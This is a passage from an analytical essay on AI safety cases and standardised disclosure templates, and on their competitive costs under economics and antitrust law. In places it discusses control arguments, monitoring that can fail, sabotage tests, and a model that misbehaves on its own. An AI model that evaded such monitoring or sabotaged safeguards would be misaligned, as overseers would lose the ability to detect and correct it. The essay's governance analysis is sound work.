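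They distinguish several types of claim. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, and a marginal claim is that it is at least as safe as something already in use. A constrained claim holds only within set limits, such as text-only use by authorised staff. A capability-limited claim is that the system cannot do a certain thing, because of either its design or the model's own behaviour. For the invented travel agent, "it cannot pay until the customer approves" would be a capability-limited claim based on the system's design.

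The difference between design and behaviour matters when somebody changes the product. If an image generator refuses a request because of an external filter, removing the filter ends the protection, but a refusal learned in training might remain, at least until someone retrains the model.

Each claim then needs an argument. A developer can argue that several safeguards together meet the safety criteria, that a system performs no worse than its predecessor, that the calculated level of risk is below a limit, that the cause of an earlier failure is gone, or that the system complies with a recognised standard. The evidence is of seven kinds: direct tests, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, data from real use, and studies of a model's internal workings.

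Lee and colleagues assemble these parts into four patterns for common problems:

| Pattern | Problem | Typical claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Testing keeps revealing new abilities and risks | Safe for a named use under named controls | Adversarial tests, investigations of failures, records of repairs |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | There are no correct answers to test against | At least as safe as an existing system | Comparisons of consistency, capability and behaviour under pressure |
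| Continuous evolution | The system keeps changing | Still acceptably safe after a given update | Repeat tests, running safety indicators, release approvals |
| Threshold comparison | Several numerical limits apply and may conflict | Meets the limits set for this use | Risk calculations and reasons for the choice of limits |

Lee and colleagues tried the marginal pattern on a pilot system for government tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. No bid has a correct score, so they claimed that the new arrangement was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for pairs of one human and the AI. They conclude that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one, and slightly better.

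The numbers support a much weaker claim. On 200 tenders, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one tender. Agreement with reviewers also does not show that an AI is fair, because an AI that shared a reviewer's preference for familiar suppliers would agree with that reviewer more often.

The tolerance is also confusing. Lee and colleagues describe it as a limit of 5% on the difference between the two arrangements, but they compare it with the 2.8% rate. If the limit applied to the difference, the AI could raise inconsistency from 3% to 8% and still pass. The template made these problems easier to find because it had separate places for the claim, the comparison and the tolerance, but it did not prevent them.

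The review of the 112 studies also found that many safety cases claimed a system was no worse than another without establishing that the other was safe. Many left out how independent, recent or repeatable their evidence was, and at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment. Lee and colleagues therefore want every template to include the comparison or threshold used, the standards for evidence, and the events that should trigger a new assessment. These three fields would be useful even in a report that did not follow the rest of their scheme.

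The argument types would make poor template fields because Lee and colleagues deliberately let them overlap. An argument from compliance with guidelines, for example, can count as an argument about risk or as one about conformity. Two developers could label the same argument differently, and a database sorted by label would then separate their entries.

### Reports that require reasons but no fixed skeleton

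Regulators and companies have mostly chosen looser documents. Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, providers of the most powerful models send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The provider must include a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" (quoted in Delaney and colleagues). The provider also describes its security measures and how people have used the model and are likely to use it, including to develop or oversee other models.

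A provider can meet this duty with an inability argument, a control argument or a mixture of the two. Unlike the cyber template, the report therefore suits both Astra and a much weaker model. But a provider can write thirty pages without separating its assumptions from its evidence, leaving the AI Office's staff to work out the structure.

Delaney and colleagues' guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, covers models that companies use internally, often before release. Anthropic, for instance, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The guide describes one risk report that companies could use for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. The report would cover the means, motive and opportunity for each of two dangers, an AI system that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals a model. These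 six groups of evidence give it more structure than the EU report but much less than the cyber template.

A developer would write a new safety case when it started using a system that was riskier than its public ones and the old case no longer held. It would report the change within 14 days, and would also report every three months whether or not anything had changed. It could leave out a type of evidence if it explained why that evidence would be uninformative. The guide cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which explained that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because GPT-5 had limited ability to act as an agent.

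The EU code applies less clearly to internal use than the state laws do, and SB 53 defines its scope by training computation, while the guide uses relative risk. A single report for all three sets of rules therefore contains more than any of the laws strictly requires, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. Companies may not volunteer the extra information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both California's law and the EU's, uses "systemic risk" to cover the risks named in each, but covers internal use only in some cases.

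The guide covers systems that are riskier than the developer's public systems, yet the developer must argue that using them adds no meaningful risk compared with publicly available AI. These claims can both be true only if the first concerns a system's potential for harm and the second concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, so a template should have a separate entry for each. The guide's standard for acceptable risk could also loosen over time, because each more dangerous public model raises the baseline for the next system.

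OpenAI's proposal applies at an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

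| Document | What the developer must justify | What the format fixes | When the developer writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability template | The model lacks dangerous cyber abilities | Claims, links, types of evidence and some grounds for doubt | Before deployment, with later revisions |
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | Required contents | Under the EU code |
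| IAPS guide | Internal use adds no meaningful risk | Two dangers, each with three groups of evidence | When risk rises, and every three months |
| OpenAI's proposal | A frontier training run can continue | Three broad headings | Before training continues |

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thinks fully carrying it out would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could agree on a common basic structure for reports, but the companies would then be designing the document others use to judge them.

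### The box-ticking objection

A developer that knows the expected shape of an argument can fill it in without thinking hard about safety. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft is a well-known example. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

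Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what their writers already believe. They see a risk of this in AI safety cases, which developers tend to write to justify releasing a model they have already built. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it passed a final round of tests. They also oppose turning safety case templates into fixed rules, because the method is meant to let developers fit the argument to the system.

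Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is a fair warning, since someone whose job is to defend a conclusion may stop looking for reasons against it. But developers who present evidence without an argument can avoid explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

The comparison with engines is only partly convincing. Engineers design an engine to a specification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, as Lee and colleagues stress. A developer can record that it removed dangerous biology from the training data, but the model may still have dangerous knowledge. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on testing than one for an engine does. The comparison works better for safeguards, because people design them and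 a safety case can record their history from the start.

Independent challenge can help prevent paper safety. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. One of these, on the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, came out in May, too late to influence any decision the company had made in the meantime. An outsider's approval is not enough either. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, which the Nimrod review criticised for supporting the work without checking it properly. As with an attestation, the reviewer should state which links it tested and which it took on trust.

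Developers can also state the reasons to doubt their own conclusions. The cyber template has a place for such reasons, which it calls defeaters, and the IAPS guide requires the strongest counterarguments to the report's conclusion. A developer could still list only objections it can easily answer. Even Goemans and colleagues name the commercial pressure against shutting down a model but don't work out a response, though they say a full safety case should include one. An unanswered objection in a published report is still useful because an auditor can start there.

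Updating a safety case is the most important protection for AI, because a case that is sound when written can be wrong a month later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. A safety case based on the original tests could have reported every result accurately and still reached the wrong conclusion. A fixed review date would not have caught this in time, so templates also need to require a review after events such as an unexpected failure, a new tool or further training.

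The objection is therefore strongest against a compulsory template that nobody challenges or revises. One of Lee and colleagues' own examples shows how little a completed template might contain. In it, a developer argues that its system follows the company's safety framework and that no system following this framework poses unacceptable risks. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the second premise, which the developer simply asserts. A regulator that checked only whether each box had an entry would accept this argument.

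### Whether two safety cases can be compared

Delaney and colleagues expect a common format to make it possible to compare companies, and Lee and colleagues propose a registry in which oversight bodies could compare systems. Neither the format nor the registry would allow anyone to rank safety cases by their conclusions, because almost every developer that releases a model will conclude that the risk is acceptable, and each may mean something different by "acceptable".

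Individual links in two safety cases are easier to compare than the whole cases. Suppose two developers both claim that their models do not help a non-expert find weaknesses in infrastructure. One sets its pass mark by testing 30 apprentices, and the other asks three experts to guess how apprentices would score. The first developer's pass mark is better supported. But if the first developer spent two days eliciting its model's capabilities and the second spent two months, the second model's low score is more believable. A reader can compare the safety cases on both points without being able to say which is stronger overall.

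Comparing one developer's safety cases over time is easier still. If the developer uses the same structure for each new model, a regulator can see when it has changed the assumed attacker, lowered a standard of evidence or left out a reason for doubt it gave before. Such a change may be justified, but the developer should have to explain it.

An inability argument and a control argument share few steps, so the most useful way to compare them is probably by what would have to go wrong for the model to cause harm and how soon anyone would find out. An inability argument fails if the tests missed an ability, which may stay hidden until someone uses it in an attack. A control argument fails if the safeguards break down, which the developer might notice earlier unless its monitoring is what failed.

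## How disclosure could harm a developer, its rivals or competition

A detailed safety case takes staff time to write, which is hardest on small firms. It also shows readers, including rivals, how the company tests and protects its models. This exposure matters most to the companies with the most to keep secret, usually the market leaders. Customers may also lose if companies learn so much about one another's plans that they stop competing hard.

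### What a rival could use

Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for the loss a firm suffers when rivals or others use information it has disclosed. The size of the loss depends on what a rival could do with the information and how easily the rival could have found it elsewhere.

| Item in a report | What a rival could do with it | Where else a rival can look | Likely loss to the developer |
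|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and mixtures | License the same sources, copy the proportions | News of licensing deals, papers from open developers | Small for broad types, large for exact proportions |
| Training methods | Skip experiments that failed | Former staff, published research | Small for a list of stages, large for a working recipe |
| Computation | Estimate the size of the dataset, budget its own run | Outside estimates, hardware purchases | Small alone, larger beside other figures |
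| Elicitation methods | Get more out of its own models | Open-source scaffolds, the developer's products | Moderate for custom tools |
| Test scores | Find weak spots and advertise against them | Running the tests itself | Small once the model is on sale |
| Safeguards | Copy the design | Probing the product | Small, though attackers may gain |

Rivals can already get much of this information from other sources. California does not enforce most non-compete clauses, so a researcher there can leave one laboratory to join a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids researchers to take confidential files or use protected secrets, but they still bring general skill and a sense of which approaches work. Companies also publish research. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its architecture and count its parameters, so reporting only a range for its size does not keep the size secret.

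A model's answers can be more useful to a rival than any document about it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, and the new model picks up some of the existing one's abilities. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it hid the raw text of the model's reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The 400-word account of training that the EU form recommends is much less useful to a rival than such outputs.

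Rivals can still learn something from a published report. A researcher who changes jobs takes some of a developer's information to one company, but a report reaches every company at once, including those that could never have hired the researcher. The developer's own figures are also more reliable than gossip or outside estimates.

Google makes a more specific argument, quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It withholds its computation figures because a rival could combine them with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data. The arithmetic supports this. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters on every token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

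computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A rival can sometimes use two harmless-looking fields to calculate a third. For example, if it knows that a model has 200 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it can work out that the developer used about 20 trillion tokens.

Reporting ranges instead of exact figures largely prevents this. If the rival knows only that the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train, the number of training tokens could be anywhere from about 3 trillion to 170 trillion. Even with the exact number, the rival would not know which 20 trillion tokens to collect. Google is right that a template's fields need checking together as well as one at a time, but its argument is a better reason to use ranges than to leave the fields blank.

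Scattering facts across many documents protects a developer less than it once did. The Index's researchers built an AI agent to search the websites of six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent missed information that the human team had found on 8 of the 100 indicators, but found extra information on 13. People still had to discard irrelevant results. A rival could build a similar tool to gather the scattered facts without a standard template.

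### Verrecchia's model of proprietary cost

Customers and investors tend to suspect the worst of a company that withholds information, which gives good companies a reason to disclose voluntarily. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed how proprietary cost limits this effect. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out Verrecchia's original model, in which a manager receives an imperfect signal of a firm's value and investors then set a price. A simpler version of the model gives the main result.

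Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the firm knows its value but investors do not. The firm can disclose its value truthfully or stay silent, but disclosing costs it an amount *c* because rivals use the information.

Take *c* = 0.1. If every firm is silent, investors price each one at the average, 0.5. A firm worth more than 0.6 would then do better by disclosing, even after paying the cost. Once those firms have disclosed, investors know that the silent ones are worth at most 0.6 and price them at 0.3, so firms worth more than 0.4 disclose too. The price of silence falls again, and more firms speak up. The process stops at the value *t* where a firm gains nothing either way. Disclosing earns it *t* − *c*, and silence earns the average of all firms between 0 and *t*:

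*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

With a cost of 0.1, then, only firms worth more than 0.2 disclose.

| Cost of disclosure | Firms that disclose | Share of all firms | Price of a silent firm | Extra cost of a mandate, averaged over all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 100% | None are silent | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those worth more than 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | Those worth more than 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.08 |

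If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, no firm discloses. At lower costs, as Zhu explains, investors cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or fairly good news that was not worth the cost of revealing.

A mandate makes the silent firms disclose as well. They make up a share 2*c* of all firms and each bears the disclosure cost *c*, so the extra cost averages 2*c*² across all firms. Doubling *c* therefore quadruples the extra cost, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the extra cost by three-quarters. This is a strong argument for ranges, short descriptions and other ways of making each answer less useful to a rival.

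A firm's loss from a mandate can be larger or smaller than its proprietary cost, *c*. If *c* = 0.1, a firm worth 0.05 could have stayed silent and been priced at 0.1. Under the mandate it ends up with −0.05, a loss of 0.15. Rivals cause 0.10 of that loss, and the other 0.05 arises because investors no longer overvalue the firm. A firm worth 0.15 loses only 0.05, because investors now recognise that it is worth more than they had assumed. When a company objects to a reporting duty, a legislator should therefore ask how much of the expected loss would come from rivals and how much from customers learning the truth.

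The model also suggests that better measurement would bring more voluntary disclosure. Richarson (2001), in an article also called *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's later finding that hiding more precise information hurts a firm more, so the threshold for disclosure falls. A common test method could have this effect on AI developers, because a good score is worth more to a developer when everybody can interpret it.

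Zhu suggests that disclosing information may do a firm less competitive harm as the information ages, which could help explain why some firms report late. A training method that gives a developer an advantage now may be common knowledge a year later, so a template could let the developer publish some fields after a delay. Delay would be much less acceptable for test results and safeguards, because people need that information while they are using the model.

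The basic model assumes that disclosure costs a firm the same whatever it knows, but an excellent training recipe is presumably more costly to reveal than a mediocre one. If the cost rises steeply enough with quality, the companies that withhold information will include some of the best. The model also includes only the disclosing firm's loss, leaving out wider effects on competition and any benefit to safety. A rival that copies a method may offer customers a better or cheaper product, which is good for competition now, though companies may invest less in research later if they expect others to copy it. Verrecchia (2001) warned in *Essays on Disclosure* that the field had no unifying theory, only stylised models that each cover a small part of the subject.

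### What developers already disclose

The Index shows which facts companies are willing to publish. It scores each developer on 100 indicators, one point each, covering the resources behind a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score fell from 58 to 40.69 between two editions, but the fall is hard to interpret because most of the indicators changed. Only 9 stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones, often with stricter requirements.

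The set of companies changed too. The nine that the Index scored in both years average about 49 in the new edition, and the four newcomers average 21.5. Still, seven of the nine scored lower than before, and some withheld facts they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, no longer gave the size of its dataset or the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Repeating the name would probably not have helped rivals, since OpenAI had already disclosed it.

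Of the Index's 100 indicators, at least 97 are met by one or more companies, compared with 82 in the first edition in 2023. IBM alone meets 95. It misses one on acceptable-use policies and one on usage data, but Anthropic has full marks in the first group and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, has full marks in the second. Two indicators are met by no company, so the total cannot exceed 98.

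The Index takes the wide range of scores as a sign that openness depends mostly on a company's own choices. The scores are reasonable evidence of what companies are able to disclose, but weaker evidence of how much disclosure harms them. Nobody has measured whether IBM lost business to rivals that read its answers. IBM also has less to lose than the leading laboratories. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final run of the main training stage. A rival with a more powerful model would have little reason to copy IBM's methods.

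IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three top scorers on the Index, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may want to know about training data and risks before they build on a model, so these companies can win sales by disclosing this. A company with a popular chatbot gains less, because few of its users would ask. The Index also gives credit to a developer that says it lacks a fact and names the company that has it, so some points are easy to earn.

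The reasons companies give for withholding information vary in quality. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages". Repeating this answer does not show that the company considered the risk of disclosure for each indicator. Google gave more specific reasons, including the danger that someone could poison its training data and the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental effects. The lack of a standard method has nothing to do with rivals, and a template that specified one would solve the problem.

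Some developers seem to withhold information because they fear lawsuits. The Index suggests that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could expose a developer to claims from people it harms. Such losses may be large, but they are not harm to competition. In its court challenge to California's training-data law, xAI relies on the argument about secrets rather than the risk of lawsuits.

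The open-weight developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta give away their models but still average only about 30 points. All three reveal the size of their training data but not which subjects or languages it covers. This would make sense if data and methods are worth more to rivals than the finished model, but fear of copyright claims would explain it equally well.

The objection that disclosure harms competition is weakest for the overlap between a model's training data and its test questions, which none of the 13 companies adequately reported. A rival would learn very little from this figure about how to build a model, but the figure could show that an impressive score came partly from memory. Measuring the overlap takes work, which may explain some of the gaps.

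### Evidence from accounts and patents

Other industries provide better evidence on what happens after a government makes firms disclose. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019), the economists Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke studied European rules that make private companies publish their accounts. These rules apply above size thresholds that differ by country, so similar firms face different duties. The economists also used a 2007 reform in Germany, where many companies had ignored their duty to publish accounts until the government began to enforce it properly.

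One study found that forcing firms to publish their accounts discouraged innovation. Competitors, suppliers and customers learned from the accounts, but this benefit did not appear to make up for the lost innovation, and innovation became concentrated in a few large firms. This is serious evidence for the objection that disclosure harms competition, because it covers harm to both the disclosing firms and the structure of the market.

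The finding about company accounts applies to AI only in part. Accounts can reveal that a small, obscure company earns high profits in a niche, which invites others to enter it, but it is already well known that there is money in language models. AI reporting forms also cover models and tests and mostly leave out profits. The finding applies better to a small developer with an unusual product, such as the hypothetical protein-design model, because a public description of the data that made the product work could reveal as much as a set of accounts.

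Evidence from patents suggests that disclosure can instead encourage research. Under the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999, the US patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the change did not affect. The law brought publication forward by about two years. Later inventors then cited the American patents sooner and more often, and very similar patents became less common, which suggests that fewer firms were duplicating each other's research. Companies with more to gain from the change also spent more on research, with an increase of 4% for firms whose delays before the law had been one standard deviation longer.

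The study is weak evidence for forcing companies to reveal secret training recipes, because a developer that publishes one gets nothing in return, whereas an inventor who publishes a patent application may gain a legal right to stop others from using the invention. The study offers better support for disclosing test methods and failures. If one laboratory reports that a safeguard broke down or that a test no longer separates strong models from weak ones, others can avoid repeating the work, and the first laboratory gives up little that customers were paying for.

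A regulator cannot predict the effects of a particular AI template from either study. Together, the studies suggest that the content of the fields matters far more than whether a template exists.

### The same cost for firms of different sizes

Reporting has fixed costs, because somebody has to learn the rules, collect the facts and check the document however few customers a developer has. Suppose this costs $600,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $6 million, but 0.01% for a developer with revenue of $6 billion. The large developer probably has more models and more complicated risks to report, but even if it spent $30 million, that would be only 0.5% of its revenue. The start-up might have to employ three fewer engineers to pay for its report, which harms competition if it would otherwise have challenged the leader.

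Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives mixed evidence on how heavy this burden is. Companies had four weeks to prepare their answers and could ask for up to two more. One declined because its team was too busy. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia also declined, though they almost certainly had the money to take part, while the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs took part and ranked second and third. The share of companies that agreed to report fell from 74% to 30% in a year, so willingness dropped sharply even among firms that had reported before.

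Size does not seem to predict openness either. In the Index's published scores, six established technology firms average 41 points and seven start-ups average 40. (The Index's text gives averages of 46.4 and 35.6, which do not match those scores.) However, the start-ups include OpenAI and Anthropic, and the sample has no very small developers, so the results don't show what a firm with thirty employees could manage. It is similarly unclear how well small developers could manage California's training-data summaries, which have no exemption for size.

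### Thresholds and simplified forms

The usual way to protect small firms is a threshold. California applies its frontier law to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for those with revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Revenue shows whether a company can pay for a report, while computation is a rough sign of what a model can do and so whether a report is needed. A revenue threshold alone would exempt a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and no sales, and would needlessly cover a profitable company selling a simple model. Combining the measures, as California does, keeps a basic duty on every frontier developer and limits the more expensive work to those that can afford it.

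A revenue threshold for disclosure can discourage firms from growing. A firm that keeps 15 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit would need another $4 million in revenue to pay for the illustrative $600,000 report. If the duty started at revenue of $20 million, the firm would have to grow by 20% past the threshold before growth paid off. At $500 million, growth of less than 1% would cover the cost. A high threshold therefore discourages growth less, but it exempts more firms.

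In *Size Management by European Private Firms to Minimize Proprietary Costs of Disclosure* (2018), Darren Bernard, David Burgstahler and Devrim Kaya found signs that private firms kept themselves just small enough to avoid publishing more information. A parent company could also split its business among subsidiaries to stay under a size threshold. California's law prevents this by counting the revenue of affiliated companies together.

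Developers could make other adjustments to stay below a threshold based on computation. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by a little over 9% and avoid California's duties, probably with only a slight loss in ability. It could also distil a small model from a large one. If the rule counted only the small model's own training, that model could be capable and still fall well below the threshold. Developers can also improve results by using more computation each time a model answers, which a threshold for training does not count.

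Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and mention the number of users as another possible measure. They recommend that governments update the figures and replace the measure if it stops serving its purpose. According to *Trust but Verify*, the choices California must still make in putting its law into practice include which companies to cover.

A simplified form is a smaller concession than an exemption. Under the EU's AI Act, small companies may provide simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. However, the short form may leave out facts a customer needs. A bank choosing between a start-up and a large supplier could reject the start-up because half its fields are missing, in which case the concession would hurt the firm it was meant to help.

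Asking small firms to fill in the same fields as everyone else, but with cheaper evidence, would be better than exempting them. STREAM already lets a small developer compare its model with a leading one instead of paying for a human study. Governments could also pay for shared testing tools or fill in standard facts from public records. These measures reduce the fixed cost of reporting, while an exemption only changes which firms pay it.

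### League tables and comparisons with rivals

Once reports use the same fields, somebody will rank the companies. A ranking can reward openness, but the Index suggests the effect is limited. Five of the 13 companies it scored belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Four of them ranked fourth to seventh, and Meta ranked ninth. The Index's researchers think such companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

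A company's rank can also depend on who prepared its report. The Index's team had to compile the answers for Anthropic, xAI and four others. For 59% of the indicators on data, computation and other resources, only companies that had prepared their own reports earned a point. Some of the six may be more secretive, but others may have lost points because outsiders could not find an answer. A company that cannot spare the staff to prepare its own report could look secretive for the same reason.

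Letting companies reply removes many errors. The Index sent each company its provisional score and discussed it with those that responded. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. Publishing the provisional scores would have misled readers badly, because the gap between a 35 and a 46 counts as a real difference in this field.

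Comparisons inside a company's own model report are riskier, because the company wants its own model to look better. A developer can give its own model the best tools and test a rival's with default settings. In the CORE-Bench results described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored far better with one scaffold than with another. A competitor could report the lower score accurately and still make the model look much weaker than customers would find it.

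The template should require the same fields for every model in a comparison, including who ran the test, which scaffold they used and the date. If the developer copied a rival's score from another source, it should say so. Giving the rival a right of reply would also help, but the rival should not be able to block publication. EU advertising law already requires comparisons with a competitor's product to be objective and to concern features that people can verify, and test scores are difficult to verify without the settings used.

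### When shared information weakens competition

Customers usually benefit from knowing more about products, but sellers can use the same information to coordinate. In the classic case, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices charged by individual concrete producers in 1993, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for the reported grades rose by 15 to 20% within a year. They attributed this to firms being able to see at once when a rival had cut its price, which meant secret discounts were no longer profitable.

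A few large firms dominate the frontier AI market, as in Danish concrete, so some entries in a template could harm competition more than they appear to. The Index gives a point for publishing a roadmap of future models and another for disclosing what a developer pays for licensed data. Both may interest the public, but a roadmap could help rivals avoid launching in competition with one another, and published payments could help them agree, without meeting, on how little to offer a newspaper for its archive. A compulsory template should leave out detailed launch plans and individual prices unless there is a strong reason to include them.

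In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing agreements as illegal in themselves, but they judge exchanges of information by their likely effects. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges can sometimes make a market more competitive. Judges consider how concentrated the market is, what information firms share and whether they share it publicly. Sharing current or future figures about named firms is riskier than sharing old averages, and secrecy adds to the risk.

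EU law is stricter in some respects. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers looser cooperation as well as formal agreements, and a private exchange of future prices can breach it even if there is no proof that customers paid more. The Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting may be enough. Truly public information causes less concern, but a public announcement that is of no use to customers can still be a signal to rivals.

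By these standards, most safety reporting is low-risk. For example, a developer might publish last month's results from a test of biological risk, along with the safeguards it has added. Customers, researchers and regulators can use this information. It concerns the past and does not reveal what the developer will charge or when it will launch its next model. If a statute requires the report, the developer is also acting without an agreement with its rivals. A private call in which two developers compare launch dates has none of these protections, even if they begin by discussing safety.

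An agreement to slow down is harder to defend. A company that announces it has paused a model after a failed safety test has made its own decision, but if it first gets its rivals to agree to pause as well, they have jointly restricted what customers can buy. Good intentions are not a general defence in American antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that public safety defence. In the EU, companies may defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers might meet that test for a narrow pause tied to a specific danger, but a general promise to release models more slowly would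 be much harder to justify.

Rivals can also break the law by agreeing to withhold information. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, which wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that this refusal was illegal. AI developers that agreed among themselves to leave a test out of their reports could face a similar case.

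The Index considered whether the Frontier Model Forum coordinates its members' disclosures and found no evidence that it does. OpenAI and Anthropic, both members, received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but three pairs of companies outside the Forum matched more closely. Alibaba and DeepSeek agreed on 88, as did Midjourney and xAI, while Midjourney and Mistral agreed on 86. Midjourney and xAI each scored only 14, so they would have agreed on at least 72 indicators whichever 14 each had met.

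Industry cooperation on safety has nevertheless become closer. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The joint standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan would go further. But companies have had less legal guidance since December 2024, when the American competition authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still lawfully warn one another of a dangerous flaw, but they have to rely more on their lawyers' reading of old cases.

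Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Reporting to a regulator does not help rivals coordinate unless the regulator passes the details on to them. Private sharing between companies can help them coordinate, and the public cannot check whether a meeting about safety stayed on that subject.

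A standards body run by the leading developers could also weaken competition through the template itself. It might leave out fields on which its members do badly, or require tests that only a company with its own biology laboratory could afford. Small developers, customers and outside researchers should therefore have a real say in which fields are included, and the body should publish its reasons for adding or dropping a field. It can do this without seeing its members' prices or launch dates.

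## Training-data summaries and the trade-secret dispute

Training data is among the information that AI developers guard most closely. The EU has required a public summary of it for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and California has required one for generative AI since January 2026. Public reporting is most likely to reveal valuable secrets when it covers training data, and xAI has gone to court to argue that it does.

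### The EU template, source by source

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary that follows an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and the reasons for it. The summary is for anyone with rights to defend, such as a newspaper checking whether a developer used its articles. It covers every stage of training, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering. Open-source models are not exempt, so the hypothetical image generator described earlier would need a summary even if its maker could skip the Model Documentation Form.

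Providers first tick a size range for each type of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range is so wide that one dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of another. Providers then describe their sources, and the level of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the provider publishes | What it can keep back |
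|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest | The size of each dataset |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and the type (text, images and so on) | Names of the licensors |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names nobody knows yet |
| The provider's own web crawling | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of site, top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90% of domain names, individual pages |
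| Users | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other services, and a general description of those services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data (written by AI) | Names of the models that produced it if they are on the market, some information about any others | Amounts and prompts |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in words | Most details |

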